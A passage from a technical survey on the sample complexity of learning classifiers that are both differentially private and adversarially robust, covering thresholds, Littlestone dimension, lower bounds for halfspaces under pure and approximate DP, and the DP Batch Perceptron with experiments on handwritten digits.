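| 0.999γ | 50,000 | 553 |
| 0.999999γ | 50,000,000 | 829 |
| γ | infinitely many | no finite number |

Each extra decimal place adds about 92 examples. These counts are upper bounds under pure DP, so better algorithms may need fewer. Someone who wanted protection at radius γ could collect a few hundred more records and get protection so close to it that the difference could not be measured.

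Even the exact radius is not a problem when the inputs have finite precision. A threshold is robustly correct on (x, y) at radius γ exactly when it is correct on the single shifted point x − γy, so robust learning of thresholds reduces to ordinary learning. If the inputs are 64-bit numbers, there are at most 2^65 shifted points and roughly as many thresholds that differ on them. The bound then gives about 1,920 examples for 5% empirical robust error at the full radius.

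Under approximate DP, sample complexity depends even less on precision. *Differentially Private Quasi-Concave Optimization* (Nissim, Tsfadia and Yan, 2025) credits Cohen and colleagues with a private threshold learner whose sample complexity grows roughly as log\*|X|, which matches the lower bound up to smaller factors. For halfspaces in d dimensions with L possible values per coordinate, the learner in *Private Component-by-Component Learning* (Karni and Tsfadia, 2026) needs about d^2.5 · log\* L examples at fixed accuracy, without assuming a margin. The known lower bound for proper learners is of order d · log\* L. At realistic precision, the dimension is the main factor in these bounds.

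The impossibility also depends on worst-case data. Bun and colleagues point out that the interior point problem is trivial for any single distribution known in advance, since an algorithm can ignore its data and output the distribution's median. The hard datasets cluster around a point at a scale that the algorithm cannot predict. *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2020) bounds the error of private learning when each worst-case input is shifted slightly at random. The bounds depend on the size of the shifts, the VC dimension and the bracketing number, which is the number of pairs of functions needed for every classifier in the class to lie between some pair.

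The exact radius is also somewhat arbitrary, because designers usually pick a round number such as γ = 0.01. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) criticises the standard theory for fixing one type of perturbation in advance, since a learner realistically cannot know which type it will face.

### Which classes can be learned both ways

For privacy alone, the Littlestone dimension determines exactly which classes of yes-or-no classifiers are learnable under approximate DP. Its definition uses complete binary trees with an input at every branching point. One branch from each input represents the label +1, and the other represents −1. The class *shatters* a tree if, for every path from the root to a leaf, some classifier in the class gives all the labels along that path. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest tree that the class shatters.

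For thresholds between 0 and 1, the tree is a binary search with 1/2 at the root. If the label of 1/2 is +1, the threshold is at or below 1/2, so the next point is 1/4. If the label is −1, the next point is 3/4. Some threshold always fits the labels so far, and on a continuum the search can continue forever, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite. The VC dimension is only 1, because no threshold can label a smaller number +1 and a larger one −1. With 500 candidate thresholds, the search ends after 8 complete levels. More generally, *Closure Properties for Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) notes that the Littlestone dimension of a finite class H is at most log|H|.

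Alon and colleagues connected this to privacy using Shelah's theorem from model theory, which implies that any class of Littlestone dimension d contains about log d embedded thresholds. A private learner for the class would have to learn those thresholds, so it needs at least on the order of log\* d examples, and no such learner exists if d is infinite. Bun, Livni and Moran proved the converse, that every class of finite Littlestone dimension is privately learnable, in *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020). Their bound on the number of examples was doubly exponential in d. Later work reduced it to about d⁶ and then d⁵, and Moran and Yan (2026) reduced it to the order of d · log d in *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes*. Some classes of Littlestone dimension d also have VC dimension d and need on the order of d examples even without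 privacy, so a bound that depends only on the Littlestone dimension can improve by at most a logarithmic factor.

Haghtalab and colleagues mention that neural networks also have infinite Littlestone dimension. So no algorithm can learn them privately when the inputs are continuous and the data is worst-case, even without an adversary at test time. A theorem that they can't be learned both privately and robustly in that setting would be true, but it would follow from the privacy requirement alone.

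Robustness alone is much less demanding, since finite VC dimension is enough. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) first proved this, using a method that could need exponentially many examples in the VC dimension. For classes that contain a perfectly robust classifier, *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) independently reached the same linear rate as Hanneke and Shaeiri, also by using a vote.

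These learners are necessarily improper. In the 2019 counterexample, the inputs lie so far apart that their neighbourhoods don't overlap. Each classifier is correct on a group of these inputs but mislabels a hidden point close to some of them, and no two classifiers for the same group mislabel the same hidden point. A proper learner has to commit to one classifier without knowing which of the unseen neighbourhoods will affect its robust risk. For any sample size, there is a distribution on which some classifier in the class is perfectly robust, while the learner's choice has robust risk above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

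This class is also easy to learn privately, since its Littlestone dimension is at most 2, and it has a learner that is both private and robust. With Euclidean distance, the points that any of its classifiers labels −1 are isolated, so an adversary can always move a negative example onto a point labelled +1. Data that some classifier in the class fits robustly must therefore be entirely positive. The rule "always answer +1" is perfectly robust on such data, and perfectly private because it ignores them. It isn't in the class, however, so the problem is impossible only when the learner must be proper, meaning that it must choose a classifier from the class.

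Finite Littlestone dimension is thus enough for privacy, and also for robustness, because the VC dimension is never larger than the Littlestone dimension. These two results do not guarantee that a single algorithm can have both properties. The exponential mechanism has both for finite classes, but nobody appears to have published a characterisation for infinite ones.

Any such characterisation would have to depend on both the class and the adversary. If the adversary cannot change anything, the joint problem is just private learning, which is possible exactly when the class has finite Littlestone dimension. At the other extreme, if the adversary can turn any input into any other, a classifier can be robust only when all the data have the same label. The algorithm then has to learn only a single bit, which it can do privately for every class, including those with infinite Littlestone dimension.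 For robustness alone, *Adversarially Robust Learning* (2022) defines a dimension that depends on both the class and the set of allowed perturbations, and is finite exactly when robust learning is possible.

Part of the difficulty is that private learning with a margin is itself not fully understood. A margin makes each classifier a partial function, undefined on inputs too close to its boundary. *Ramsey Theorems for Trees and a General 'Private Learning Implies Online Learning'* (2024) proves that a class of partial functions must have finite Littlestone dimension to be privately learnable, but leaves open whether finite dimension is sufficient.

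In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021), Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro considered a learner that isn't told what the adversary can do. It can only submit a classifier and a labelled example to a perfect attacker, which either returns a successful attack or confirms that there is none. They proved that a class is robustly learnable in this way if and only if its Littlestone dimension is finite. The same condition holds for private learning, so the two theories may be closer than they look. However, their algorithms are not private, and the result doesn't show how to make them private.

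## Linear classifiers under pure differential privacy: a proved extra cost

On a line, private and robust learning needs few samples if the robustness radius is slightly reduced, but in many dimensions the same reduction does not remove the need for extra samples that Ghazi and colleagues proved for halfspaces under pure DP. Their proof is short enough to give in full.

### The halfspace model

Each input x is a list of d numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, scaled so that its Euclidean length is at most 1. A unit vector w defines a halfspace, which labels x by the sign of the inner product ⟨w, x⟩. Its boundary is the hyperplane through the origin perpendicular to w, and ⟨w, x⟩ is the signed distance from that boundary to x.

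The *margin* of the halfspace on an example (x, y) is y⟨w, x⟩. When the halfspace labels x correctly, the margin is positive and equals the distance from x to the boundary. An adversary does best by moving x straight towards the boundary, which lowers the margin by the length of the move. So if the margin is at least γ, the halfspace still labels x correctly after any change of length up to γ, ignoring ties on the boundary. Its robust risk is the probability that a random example has a margin below γ.

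The learner gets n examples from an unknown distribution on which some halfspace w\* has zero robust risk at radius γ. For every such distribution, it must output, with probability at least 1 − ξ, a classifier whose robust risk at radius 0.9γ is at most α. The learner may be improper, meaning that it can output any function from inputs to labels.

### What each property costs alone

Robust learning without privacy takes on the order of 1/γ² examples at a fixed accuracy, however many dimensions there are. The reason is easiest to see with the perceptron, one of the oldest learning algorithms. It starts with w = 0 and adds yx to w whenever it misclassifies an example (x, y). Each correction raises ⟨w, w\*⟩ by at least γ, because w\* has a margin of at least γ on every example. It raises ‖w‖² by at most 1, because x has length at most 1 and y⟨w, x⟩ was not positive. After M corrections,

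γM ≤ ⟨w, w\*⟩ ≤ ‖w‖ ≤ √M,

and so M ≤ 1/γ². At γ = 0.05 the perceptron makes at most 400 corrections, whether the inputs have ten dimensions or ten million. A variant that also corrects examples whose margin is too small needs a number of the same order, and it ends with a margin of at least 0.95γ on all the training data.

A large margin on the training data also limits the error on new data. Ghazi and colleagues use a 2002 bound by Bartlett and Mendelson that does not depend on the dimension d. If a halfspace has margin γ on all n training examples, its robust risk at radius 0.95γ is at most a constant times √(ln(4/ξ)/(nγ²)). *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) shows that, under the same condition, the ordinary error on new data is at most on the order of ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n), plus a small term for the failure probability. A lower bound from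 2020 shows that this is the best possible bound of its type, up to a constant factor.

Private learning without robustness needs a similar number of examples. Nguyễn, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2019), in *Efficient Private Algorithms for Learning Large-Margin Halfspaces*, designed a private learner that needs about 1/(αεγ²) examples, up to logarithmic factors. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Adapting to Linear Separable Subsets with Large-Margin in Differentially Private Learning*, describe it as the first private learner for this problem whose error does not depend on the dimension.

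The learner uses random projection to avoid dependence on the dimension d. It draws a matrix P with d columns and about 1/γ² rows, whose entries are random signs scaled to a fixed size, and replaces every input x with the shorter vector Px. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, P almost always nearly preserves the length of a given vector and the inner product of two given vectors, so the projected data still have a margin close to γ. In the smaller space, the learner lays out a grid of candidate halfspaces and picks one, ŵ, with the exponential mechanism. The logarithm of the number of candidates determines the number of examples needed, and it is about 1/γ², up to logarithmic factors. The learner returns the vector Pᵀŵ, which labels an input x by the sign of ⟨ŵ, Px⟩.

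The pure-DP version takes time exponential in 1/γ², but the number of examples it needs is close to optimal. Nguyễn and colleagues proved that a proper learner under pure DP needs at least on the order of 1/(εγ²) examples when d is that large, and Ghazi and colleagues extended the bound to improper learners.

### The proof that both together cost more

Every pure-DP learner in this model, proper or improper, provably needs at least on the order of d/ε examples. This bound holds for any γ up to 0.99 and any α up to 0.49, even if the learner succeeds only 10% of the time.

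The proof uses a *packing*, a very large collection of distributions such that no classifier is acceptable for more than one of them. With few records, a private learner's output cannot depend strongly on the data. Whichever distribution the data came from, the learner must therefore give some probability to the acceptable classifiers for every distribution in the collection. If the collection is large enough, these probabilities would add up to more than 1, which is impossible.

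The construction starts from K unit vectors w₁, ..., w_K that point in very different directions. Ghazi and colleagues take them from an error-correcting code, which gives K = 2^Ω(d) vectors whose inner products are all below 0.01 in size. The argument works as long as no inner product exceeds 0.588, which allows a simpler construction with a better constant. Each vector has d coordinates equal to +1/√d or −1/√d, with signs chosen by coin flips, and we add vectors to the list one at a time. By Hoeffding's inequality, the inner product of a new vector with any given earlier one exceeds 0.588 with probability at most e^(−0.588²d/2), which is less than e^(−0.17d). While the list has fewer than e^(0.17d) vectors, there is a positive chance that a new vector's inner products with all of them are at most 0.588, so the list can grow to that length. For d = 10,000, that is more than 10^738 vectors.

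For each vector wᵢ, let Dᵢ be the distribution that produces either the input 1.01γwᵢ with label +1 or the input −1.01γwᵢ with label −1, each with probability 1/2. The halfspace wᵢ classifies both examples with margin 1.01γ, so its robust risk at radius γ is zero and Dᵢ is a valid problem for the learner.

Let Gᵢ be the set of all classifiers whose robust risk on Dᵢ at radius 0.9γ is at most 0.49. Since Dᵢ has only two equally likely examples, robust risk on it can only be 0, 1/2 or 1, so every classifier in Gᵢ has robust risk 0. Suppose that some classifier h belonged to both Gᵢ and Gⱼ, for two different vectors. Then h would label every point within 0.9γ of 1.01γwᵢ as +1, and every point within 0.9γ of −1.01γwⱼ as −1. The distance between the centres of these two balls is

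1.01γ · ‖wᵢ + wⱼ‖ = 1.01γ · √(2 + 2⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩) ≤ 1.01γ · √3.176 ≤ 1.8γ.

The midpoint between the centres is therefore within 0.9γ of both, and h would have to give it both labels. So no classifier belongs to two of the sets.

Now run the learner on n records from Dᵢ. It outputs a member of Gᵢ with probability at least 1 − ξ. By the same chain of neighbours as in the single-bit example, removing all n records lowers this probability by a factor of at most e^(εn), so on the *empty* dataset the learner still outputs a member of Gᵢ with probability at least (1 − ξ)e^(−εn). The same is true for all K distributions. Since the sets do not overlap, the K probabilities add up to at most 1:

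K · (1 − ξ) · e^(−εn) ≤ 1, so n ≥ (ln K + ln(1 − ξ))/ε ≥ (0.17d + ln(1 − ξ))/ε.

With d = 10,000, ε = 1 and a success probability of only 10%, this gives n ≥ 1,698. As with the fairness theorem, the argument fails when δ is positive, so it applies only to pure DP.

The proof assumes only that h gives each input one label, so the bound also covers voting schemes and neural networks, even with unlimited computing time. Training a neural network under pure DP with a guarantee for every distribution that a halfspace can separate with margin γ requires this many examples too. The network might need far fewer on a particular dataset, because the bound concerns the worst case.

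The lower bound also holds for a learner that knows in advance that its data come from one of the K distributions. Such a learner needs very few records for either property alone. Robustness without privacy takes one record, since dividing yx by its length gives wᵢ exactly. To get privacy without robustness, the learner can draw a random direction v before it looks at the data. Either v or −v classifies both points of Dᵢ correctly, so the learner only has to find out which, and at ε = 1 the exponential mechanism does this with 99% probability from 10 records. In 10,000 dimensions, the learner therefore needs 1 record for robustness, 10 for privacy and at least 1,698 for both, on the same distributions. Requiring both takes so many more records because a robust learner has to single out wᵢ from e^(0.17d) possibilities, whereas accuracy requires only one bit of information about wᵢ.

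The 10% reduction in the radius doesn't help here, unlike on a line. When two of the vectors are at right angles, the centres of their balls are about 1.41γ apart, so the balls overlap at any radius above roughly 0.71γ. For any required radius above that, the same proof gives a bound proportional to d, but with a smaller constant. At 0.8γ, the bound drops from 0.17d to about 0.03d. Below roughly 0.71γ, this construction fails.

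### How large the gap is

Suppose inputs have d = 10,000 dimensions, as greyscale images of 100 × 100 pixels do, and the margin is γ = 0.05. If we ignore constants, logarithms and the dependence on α and ε, privacy alone or robustness alone requires 1/γ² = 400 examples. Both together require 10,000, or 25 times as many.

The gap depends heavily on the margin. For d = 10,000, with the same simplifications:

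| Margin γ | Privacy alone or robustness alone | Both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 10,000 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.005 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

A wider margin reduces the number of samples needed for privacy or robustness alone, but not the number needed for both together. The gap is therefore largest on wide-margin data, which look easiest to learn. It closes at γ = 0.01, where 1/γ² reaches d.

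In lower dimensions than that, ordinary learning already needs as many examples as learning that is both private and robust. Suppose the inputs are the d coordinate vectors, each with a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else, and their labels s₁, ..., s_d are arbitrary. The halfspace w = (s₁, ..., s_d)/√d classifies all the inputs correctly with margin 1/√d, which is at least γ when d ≤ 1/γ². One input's label doesn't help predict another's, so even a learner that is neither private nor robust has to see a fixed fraction of the d inputs.

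A learner that is both private and robust needs hardly more examples. It can lay a grid of candidates over the unit vectors so that one is always within 0.1γ of w\*, and that candidate has a margin of at least 0.9γ. About (20/γ)^d candidates are enough, and choosing among them with the exponential mechanism takes on the order of d · ln(1/γ)/ε examples. When d is at most about 1/γ², all three sample sizes are therefore of order d at constant ε, up to a logarithmic factor.

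### Why random projection does not preserve robustness

In high dimensions, the private learner of Nguyễn and colleagues avoids needing on the order of d samples by working in a space of about 1/γ² dimensions. Their theorem guarantees that the halfspace it returns has low classification error, but not that it has a margin in the original space. Mapping the halfspace back to that space can remove most of the margin.

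With d = 10,000 and γ = 0.05 again, suppose P has exactly m = 400 rows, ignoring the constants and logarithms in the real algorithm. Every entry of P is ±1/√m = ±0.05, so each row has length 5. P roughly preserves the length of a vector chosen without knowledge of P. The training inputs are such vectors, so the projected data keep their margin. But P makes a vector that points along one of its rows about five times as long. The adversary chooses the perturbation after seeing the trained classifier, so it can choose directions that P stretches.

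The same thing can be read off the returned vector Pᵀŵ. If ŵ has length 1, then Pᵀŵ has length about √(d/m) = 5. Suppose that ŵ has the full margin of 0.05 on a projected example. The distance from the original input to the boundary is

⟨Pᵀŵ, x⟩ / ‖Pᵀŵ‖ ≈ 0.05 / 5 = 0.01,

and the task requires 0.045. The classifier labels x correctly, but an adversary can change its answer with a perturbation less than a quarter as long as the one it should withstand.

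In general, the margin shrinks by a factor of about √(m/d). With m = 1/γ², it ends up near 1/√d, however wide it was originally. Keeping 90% of the original margin would take at least 0.81d rows, so the projection would barely reduce the dimension. The packing argument rules out any method of mapping back from the smaller space that restores the margin under pure DP with far fewer than d/ε examples.

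*Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private* (Hayes, Balle and Kumar, 2022) also finds a term that grows with the dimension d, for a different training method. It bounds how fast noisy gradient descent reduces the adversarial loss of a linear classifier on separable data. The bound includes the squared length of the privacy noise vector, which is about dσ² if the noise in each coordinate has variance σ². The same term appears in the paper's bound for ordinary private training, so it doesn't establish a joint cost by itself. The two cases differ because projection can remove the dependence on d when only accuracy matters.

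The need for order d samples also comes from protecting the whole record. *Algorithms with More Granular Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead protects against a change to one attribute of one person's record, such as a single coordinate of x. For inputs with ±1 coordinates, it gives a robust halfspace learner that satisfies a version of this guarantee with parameter ε₀ and has a sample complexity that doesn't depend on d. The protection is much weaker, because a guarantee of ε₀ = 1 for each of 10,000 attributes can amount to ε = 10,000 for the whole record. The sample bound also grows as 1/γ⁴, which is 160,000 at γ = 0.05, so it improves on a bound of order d only when d is even larger.

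### A matching algorithm

Ghazi and colleagues also proved that, for fixed α, a pure-DP learner can be robust at radius 0.9γ using on the order of max(d, 1/γ²)/ε examples. When d is at least 1/γ², this matches the lower bound up to a constant factor.

Their learner applies the exponential mechanism to all unit vectors and scores each one by the number of training examples on which its margin is below 0.95γ. It needs more examples when good vectors are rarer. The grid argument counts a vector as good only if it lies within 0.1γ of w\*, and such vectors become rarer as γ shrinks, which produces the factor ln(1/γ). Ghazi and colleagues noticed that many vectors farther away are good too.

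Let w be a random unit vector whose inner product with w\* is 0.99. Then w is the sum of 0.99w\* and a perpendicular part of length about 0.14 in a random direction. The first part keeps 99% of the margin. The inner product of the second part with any given input is typically no larger than about 0.14/√d, which is much smaller than γ when d is much larger than 1/γ². So w has a margin of at least 0.95γ on most training examples. The share of unit vectors this close to w\* is roughly e^(−2d), which does not depend on γ, so the factor ln(1/γ) disappears. The bound by Bartlett and Mendelson then turns a margin of 0.95γ on the training data into robustness at 0.9γ on new data.

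The theorem doesn't guarantee anything about running time, and its constants are enormous. With the constants in the proof, it requires more than 10^20 examples at d = 10,000. The cruder grid argument gives a more useful figure at this scale, showing that with γ = 0.05 and ε = 1, about 2.4 million examples are enough to bring the robust error on the training data down to 5%. The explicit lower bound is only 1,698, so the theory determines how the required number of examples grows with d much more precisely than it determines the number for any particular problem.

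Together, the two bounds prove a separation in sample complexity. Privacy and robustness are compatible for halfspaces in any finite number of dimensions, but every pure-DP algorithm needs the extra samples in the worst case. For hospital scans of 512 × 512 pixels, d is 262,144, and a guarantee for every distribution with a margin requires at least about 45,000 scans at ε = 1 and 450,000 at ε = 0.1. A large hospital network might have that many, and its scans may well be easier to learn from than the distributions in the proof.

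## Linear classifiers under approximate differential privacy: a partly open gap

Under pure DP, learning a halfspace both privately and robustly takes on the order of d examples. Most private training in practice, including DP-SGD, allows a small positive δ, which reduces the number to about √d/γ. When d is well above 1/γ², this is still more than the 1/γ² examples needed for privacy or robustness alone. Ghazi and colleagues proved that the extra examples are necessary for proper learners, which must output a halfspace. Whether improper learners also need them is an open question.

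### What a positive δ changes

The packing proof removed the n records one at a time, and each removal lowered the probability of an acceptable output by a factor of at most e^ε. With a positive δ, each removal can also subtract up to δ. If a learner succeeds with probability 0.9 on n records, then all we can conclude is that on the empty dataset its probability of the same outputs is at least

0.9 · e^(−εn) − δ · (e^(−ε) + e^(−2ε) + ... + e^(−εn)).

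At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this expression is negative for n ≥ 15, so it imposes no limit there. Steinke and Ullman (2017) remark in *Tight Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Selection* that packing arguments give only trivial lower bounds when δ is positive.

The distributions in the packing proof also become easy to learn under approximate DP. All records from a given distribution have the same vector yx, which points along the correct halfspace wᵢ. An algorithm can count how many records support each vector and add Laplace noise to every nonzero count, where the noise exceeds t with probability e^(−εt)/2. It then publishes any vector whose noisy count is above 1 + ln(1/(2δ))/ε. If only one record supports a vector, the algorithm publishes it with probability δ, which approximate DP allows and pure DP does not. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the threshold is about 14.1, and 19 records give a 99%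 chance of publishing wᵢ in any number of dimensions. Under pure DP, the same task in 10,000 dimensions needs at least 1,698 records.

### Fingerprinting

A lower bound for approximate DP requires records that differ from one another, so that no single vector is supported by many of them. Bun, Ullman and Vadhan found a way to use such records in *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013), and Steinke and Ullman's version is the relevant one for halfspaces.

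Suppose a dataset records which of d genetic traits each of n patients has. Each trait j has a frequency Pⱼ drawn at random between 0 and 1, and each patient has the trait with probability Pⱼ. An algorithm takes the n records and outputs a vector M of d numbers between −1 and 1, which should be positive for traits with a frequency above 1/2 and negative for the rest. The frequencies have to be random, because an algorithm with known frequencies built in could answer correctly without using the records, which would make it perfectly private.

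Without privacy, an algorithm can achieve, on average, two-thirds of the highest possible correlation with the frequencies using only one patient. It outputs +1 for each trait the patient has and −1 for each trait the patient lacks. But Steinke and Ullman proved that any differentially private algorithm with ε = 1 and δ at most a small constant divided by n needs on the order of √d patients to achieve a fixed fraction of the highest possible correlation.

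The proof tracks how much the output resembles the individual records. If Xᵢ is the list of zeros and ones for patient i, let

Z = ⟨M, X₁ − P⟩ + ... + ⟨M, Xₙ − P⟩.

Privacy keeps Z small. If a fresh patient replaces patient i in the data, M no longer depends on Xᵢ, so ⟨M, Xᵢ − P⟩ averages zero and is typically no larger than about √d. Because M is private, putting patient i back changes M's distribution only slightly. Each term of Z therefore averages at most on the order of √d, and Z averages at most on the order of n√d.

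Accuracy makes Z large. Suppose 80 of 100 patients have a trait. Since every frequency was equally likely beforehand, the best estimate of Pⱼ is 81/102, or about 0.794, slightly below the sample's 0.8. The sample therefore contains on average about 0.59 more patients with the trait than Pⱼ would predict, and an algorithm that outputs +1 for this trait adds 0.59 to Z. A larger sample doesn't remove this excess. If 80% of a million patients had the trait, it would be about 0.6. Over d traits, the total is on the order of d. Comparing this with n√d shows that n must be at least on the order of √d. Steinke and Ullman offer this half of the argument only as intuition, and their full proof is more technical.

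The same calculation works as a membership inference attack. Someone who knows M and the approximate frequencies can compute ⟨M, Y − P⟩ for a target with record Y. This score averages zero for people outside the dataset and about d/n for members. When n is much smaller than √d, the members' average is far above the score's typical fluctuation of √d, so an accurate output computed from too few records reveals who was in the dataset.

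### From trait frequencies to halfspaces

To apply this to robust learning, Ghazi and colleagues turn each patient into a training example. The input x has coordinate +1/√d for each trait the patient has and −1/√d for each trait they lack, so its length is 1, and its label is +1. Let μ be the average input. In high dimensions, ⟨μ, x⟩ is close to 1/3 for nearly every x. Discarding the rare inputs for which ⟨μ, x⟩ is below 0.01 barely changes the distribution, and the halfspace μ has a margin of at least 0.01 on the rest.

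Suppose a private proper learner outputs a unit vector w with a constant margin on nearly all inputs. The average of ⟨w, x⟩, which equals ⟨w, μ⟩, is then at least roughly that constant. So w is correlated with the trait frequencies, and the learner must have used on the order of √d examples. This step requires robustness because a halfspace could classify every input correctly with margins of only 1/√d, and it would then reveal almost nothing about μ.

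For smaller margins, the proof combines many copies of this problem. It divides the d coordinates into T² equal blocks, where T is about 0.01/γ, and gives each block its own random frequencies. Each example contains one patient's traits in a randomly chosen block and zeros everywhere else. A single halfspace can classify examples from all the blocks, but the length of its weight vector is split among them, which reduces its margin from 0.01 to about γ. If T = 10, there are 100 blocks, each with d/100 coordinates, so each block needs √d/10 examples. An example helps with only one block, so the total is 100 · √d/10 = 10√d. In general, the total is of order T√d, or √d/γ.

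The resulting theorem states that every proper learner with ε < 1 and δ much smaller than 1/n needs at least on the order of min(√d/γ, d) examples. The proof covers γ up to 0.01 and learners whose robust risk and failure probability are both at most one in a million. Those are demanding targets, but the theorem gives only the bound's growth rate anyway.

Ignoring constants, d = 10,000 and γ = 0.05 give 2,000 examples for both properties, against 400 for either one alone and 10,000 for both under pure DP. That margin is wider than the proof covers, so these figures only illustrate the formula. For d = 1,000,000 and margins within the proven range, the same simplification gives:

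| Margin γ | Privacy alone or robustness alone | Both, approximate DP, proper learner | Both, pure DP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.005 | 40,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.002 | 250,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The sample complexity under approximate DP is always the geometric mean of the other two, so allowing a small δ halves the gap on a logarithmic scale.

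### DP Batch Perceptron

An efficient algorithm matches this bound up to logarithmic factors, for fixed ε and α. Ghazi and colleagues call it DP Batch Perceptron. It is a private version of the perceptron that works on random batches. Starting from the weight vector w = 0, each round works as follows:

1. Put each training example in the batch independently with probability p, which is about γ.
2. Find the examples in the batch on which the current halfspace has a margin below 0.95γ.
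3. Count them and add Laplace noise to the count. If the noisy count is below a small fraction of the expected batch size, stop and return w, scaled to length 1.
4. Otherwise, add yx to w for each of these examples, and add Gaussian noise to every coordinate of w.

The algorithm gives up if it has not stopped after a number of rounds of order 1/γ².

Without the noise, it must stop by then for much the same reason as the ordinary perceptron. Suppose each round finds m low-margin examples. The ideal halfspace w\* has a margin of at least γ on all of them, so ⟨w, w\*⟩ grows by at least γm per round. The examples have smaller margins under w itself, so once w is longer than 50m/γ, its length grows by at most 0.96γm per round. Since ⟨w, w\*⟩ can never exceed the length of w, after i rounds

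γmi ≤ 50m/γ + 0.96γmi,

and so i ≤ 1,250/γ².

The noise makes the bound depend on the dimension d. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each coordinate, the noise vector has length about σ√d. It is nearly perpendicular to w, so it lengthens w by about γσ²d/m. To keep this increase well below γm, m must be larger than about σ√d. The batch contains only a fraction γ of the data, so the whole dataset needs at least on the order of √d/γ examples. The noise also changes ⟨w, w\*⟩ by about σ, which adds a requirement of order 1/γ². The full bound is max(√d/γ, 1/γ²)/ε, up to logarithmic factors and the dependence on α.

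Each round uses a random fraction γ of the records, so its privacy loss is about γε. Under approximate DP, the total loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so after 1/γ² rounds it is about (1/γ) · γε = ε. Summing the losses directly would give ε/γ, which is 20 times as much at γ = 0.05.

An earlier general-purpose algorithm for private optimisation needs no more examples than this, but its running time is of order n²d. DP Batch Perceptron's running time is about nd/γ, which is 100 times shorter when n = 2,000 and γ = 0.05.

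### Experiments on handwritten digits

In the same 2021 paper, Ghazi and colleagues tested the algorithm on MNIST and USPS, two sets of handwritten digit images. They trained one halfspace per digit and classified each image as the digit whose weight vector had the largest inner product with it. They made a single pass over the data and dropped the early stopping rule. For comparison, they trained small convolutional networks with DP-SGD at the same privacy level. The algorithm was designed for robustness, but these networks had no adversarial training.

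On MNIST at ε = 0.5, the linear classifiers and the networks had similar accuracy on unaltered images, but the networks' accuracy fell much faster as the allowed perturbation grew. At ε = 1 and ε = 2, the networks were noticeably more accurate on unaltered images, but the linear classifiers overtook them at larger radii. The results on USPS followed the same pattern at ε = 0.5 and ε = 1, but at ε = 2 the network stayed slightly more robust at most of the radii tested.

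The researchers measured robustness differently for the two kinds of model. For a linear classifier, they could compute it exactly. If y is the correct digit and y′ another digit, the shortest change that makes y′ win has length

(⟨w_y, x⟩ − ⟨w_y′, x⟩) / ‖w_y − w_y′‖.

The smallest of these nine distances is the image's exact robustness radius, so no attack within that radius can succeed. The networks' robustness had to be estimated with a gradient-based attack, which can miss adversarial examples, so their measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value.

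This makes some of the comparisons more reliable than others. A better attack on the network could only have widened the linear classifiers' lead in the comparisons they won, but it might have reversed the result on USPS, where the network did better.

Ghazi and colleagues also tried a more flexible version of their method with a Gaussian kernel, which replaces the pixels with many randomly chosen wave functions of the image. It improved accuracy on unaltered images, especially on MNIST, but its certified robustness soon fell below that of the networks. This comparison can't establish which was more robust, because the certificate gives only a lower limit for the kernel classifiers, while the figure for the networks is an upper limit.

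The experiments show that a private linear classifier can withstand moderate perturbations on an easy image task. They don't test whether a network trained to be both private and robust would do better.

### The gap for improper learners

The best published algorithm for robust learning under approximate DP needs about √d/γ examples, even among improper learners, which may output any classifier. For improper learners, the best lower bound from Ghazi and colleagues is only of order 1/γ², or 1/(εγ²) with the dependence on ε. Their proof uses privacy alone. It takes 1/γ² perpendicular directions and gives each an unknown sign, which determines the labels along it. Learning one sign privately takes on the order of 1/ε records, as in the single-bit example, and each record concerns only one sign. The chains of neighbouring datasets in the proof are short, so a small enough δ does not accumulate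 enough to invalidate it.

The gap is a factor of γ√d, which is 5 for d = 10,000 and γ = 0.05 and grows with d. If an improper learner needed only 1/γ² examples, then under the most widely used form of DP, a private learner for this problem could also be robust without needing more examples, up to constant and logarithmic factors. A proof that improper learners need √d/γ examples would instead show that any learner needs more examples to be both private and robust than to be private alone.

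The existing proof doesn't extend directly to improper learners. In its detailed version every example has the label +1, so an improper learner can avoid all robust errors by always predicting +1. A proper learner can't use that rule, because a halfspace through the origin gives opposite labels to opposite points. The outline of the proof rules out the constant rule by adding a mirrored example, −x with label −1, for every x. But the argument still compares the weight vector w with the trait frequencies, and an arbitrary classifier has no weight vector.

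One reason to think an improper method might need fewer records is that the number needed for a *single* private and robust prediction does not grow with d. One can split the data into groups of about 1/γ² records, train an ordinary robust halfspace on each group, and have the halfspaces vote on the new input, with Laplace noise added to the vote. One record affects only one vote, so on the order of 1/ε groups are enough. If most of the halfspaces are right on every perturbation of an input, the adversary can't change the majority. But a published classifier must answer every possible query, and each separate vote uses up more of the privacy budget. An improper learner that needs fewer records would have to publish all the answers at once, using roughly the privacy budget of one vote.

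A similar gap exists for privacy without robustness. For halfspaces on a grid with L values per coordinate, the lower bound of order d · log\* L holds only for proper learners, and Karni and Tsfadia list a lower bound of only d + log\* L for improper ones. Progress has come from better algorithms, with Nissim and colleagues' 2025 upper bound growing as d^5.5 and Karni and Tsfadia reducing the exponent to 2.5 in October 2026. Their learner chooses the halfspace one coordinate at a time. Because each private choice is approximate, it can leave no halfspace that fits all the data, so the learner then relabels a fresh sample to make a perfect fit possible again. Neither paper covers perturbed test inputs.

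As of December 2026, no published proof, whether by people or by AI, appears to have closed the gap for robust improper learners.

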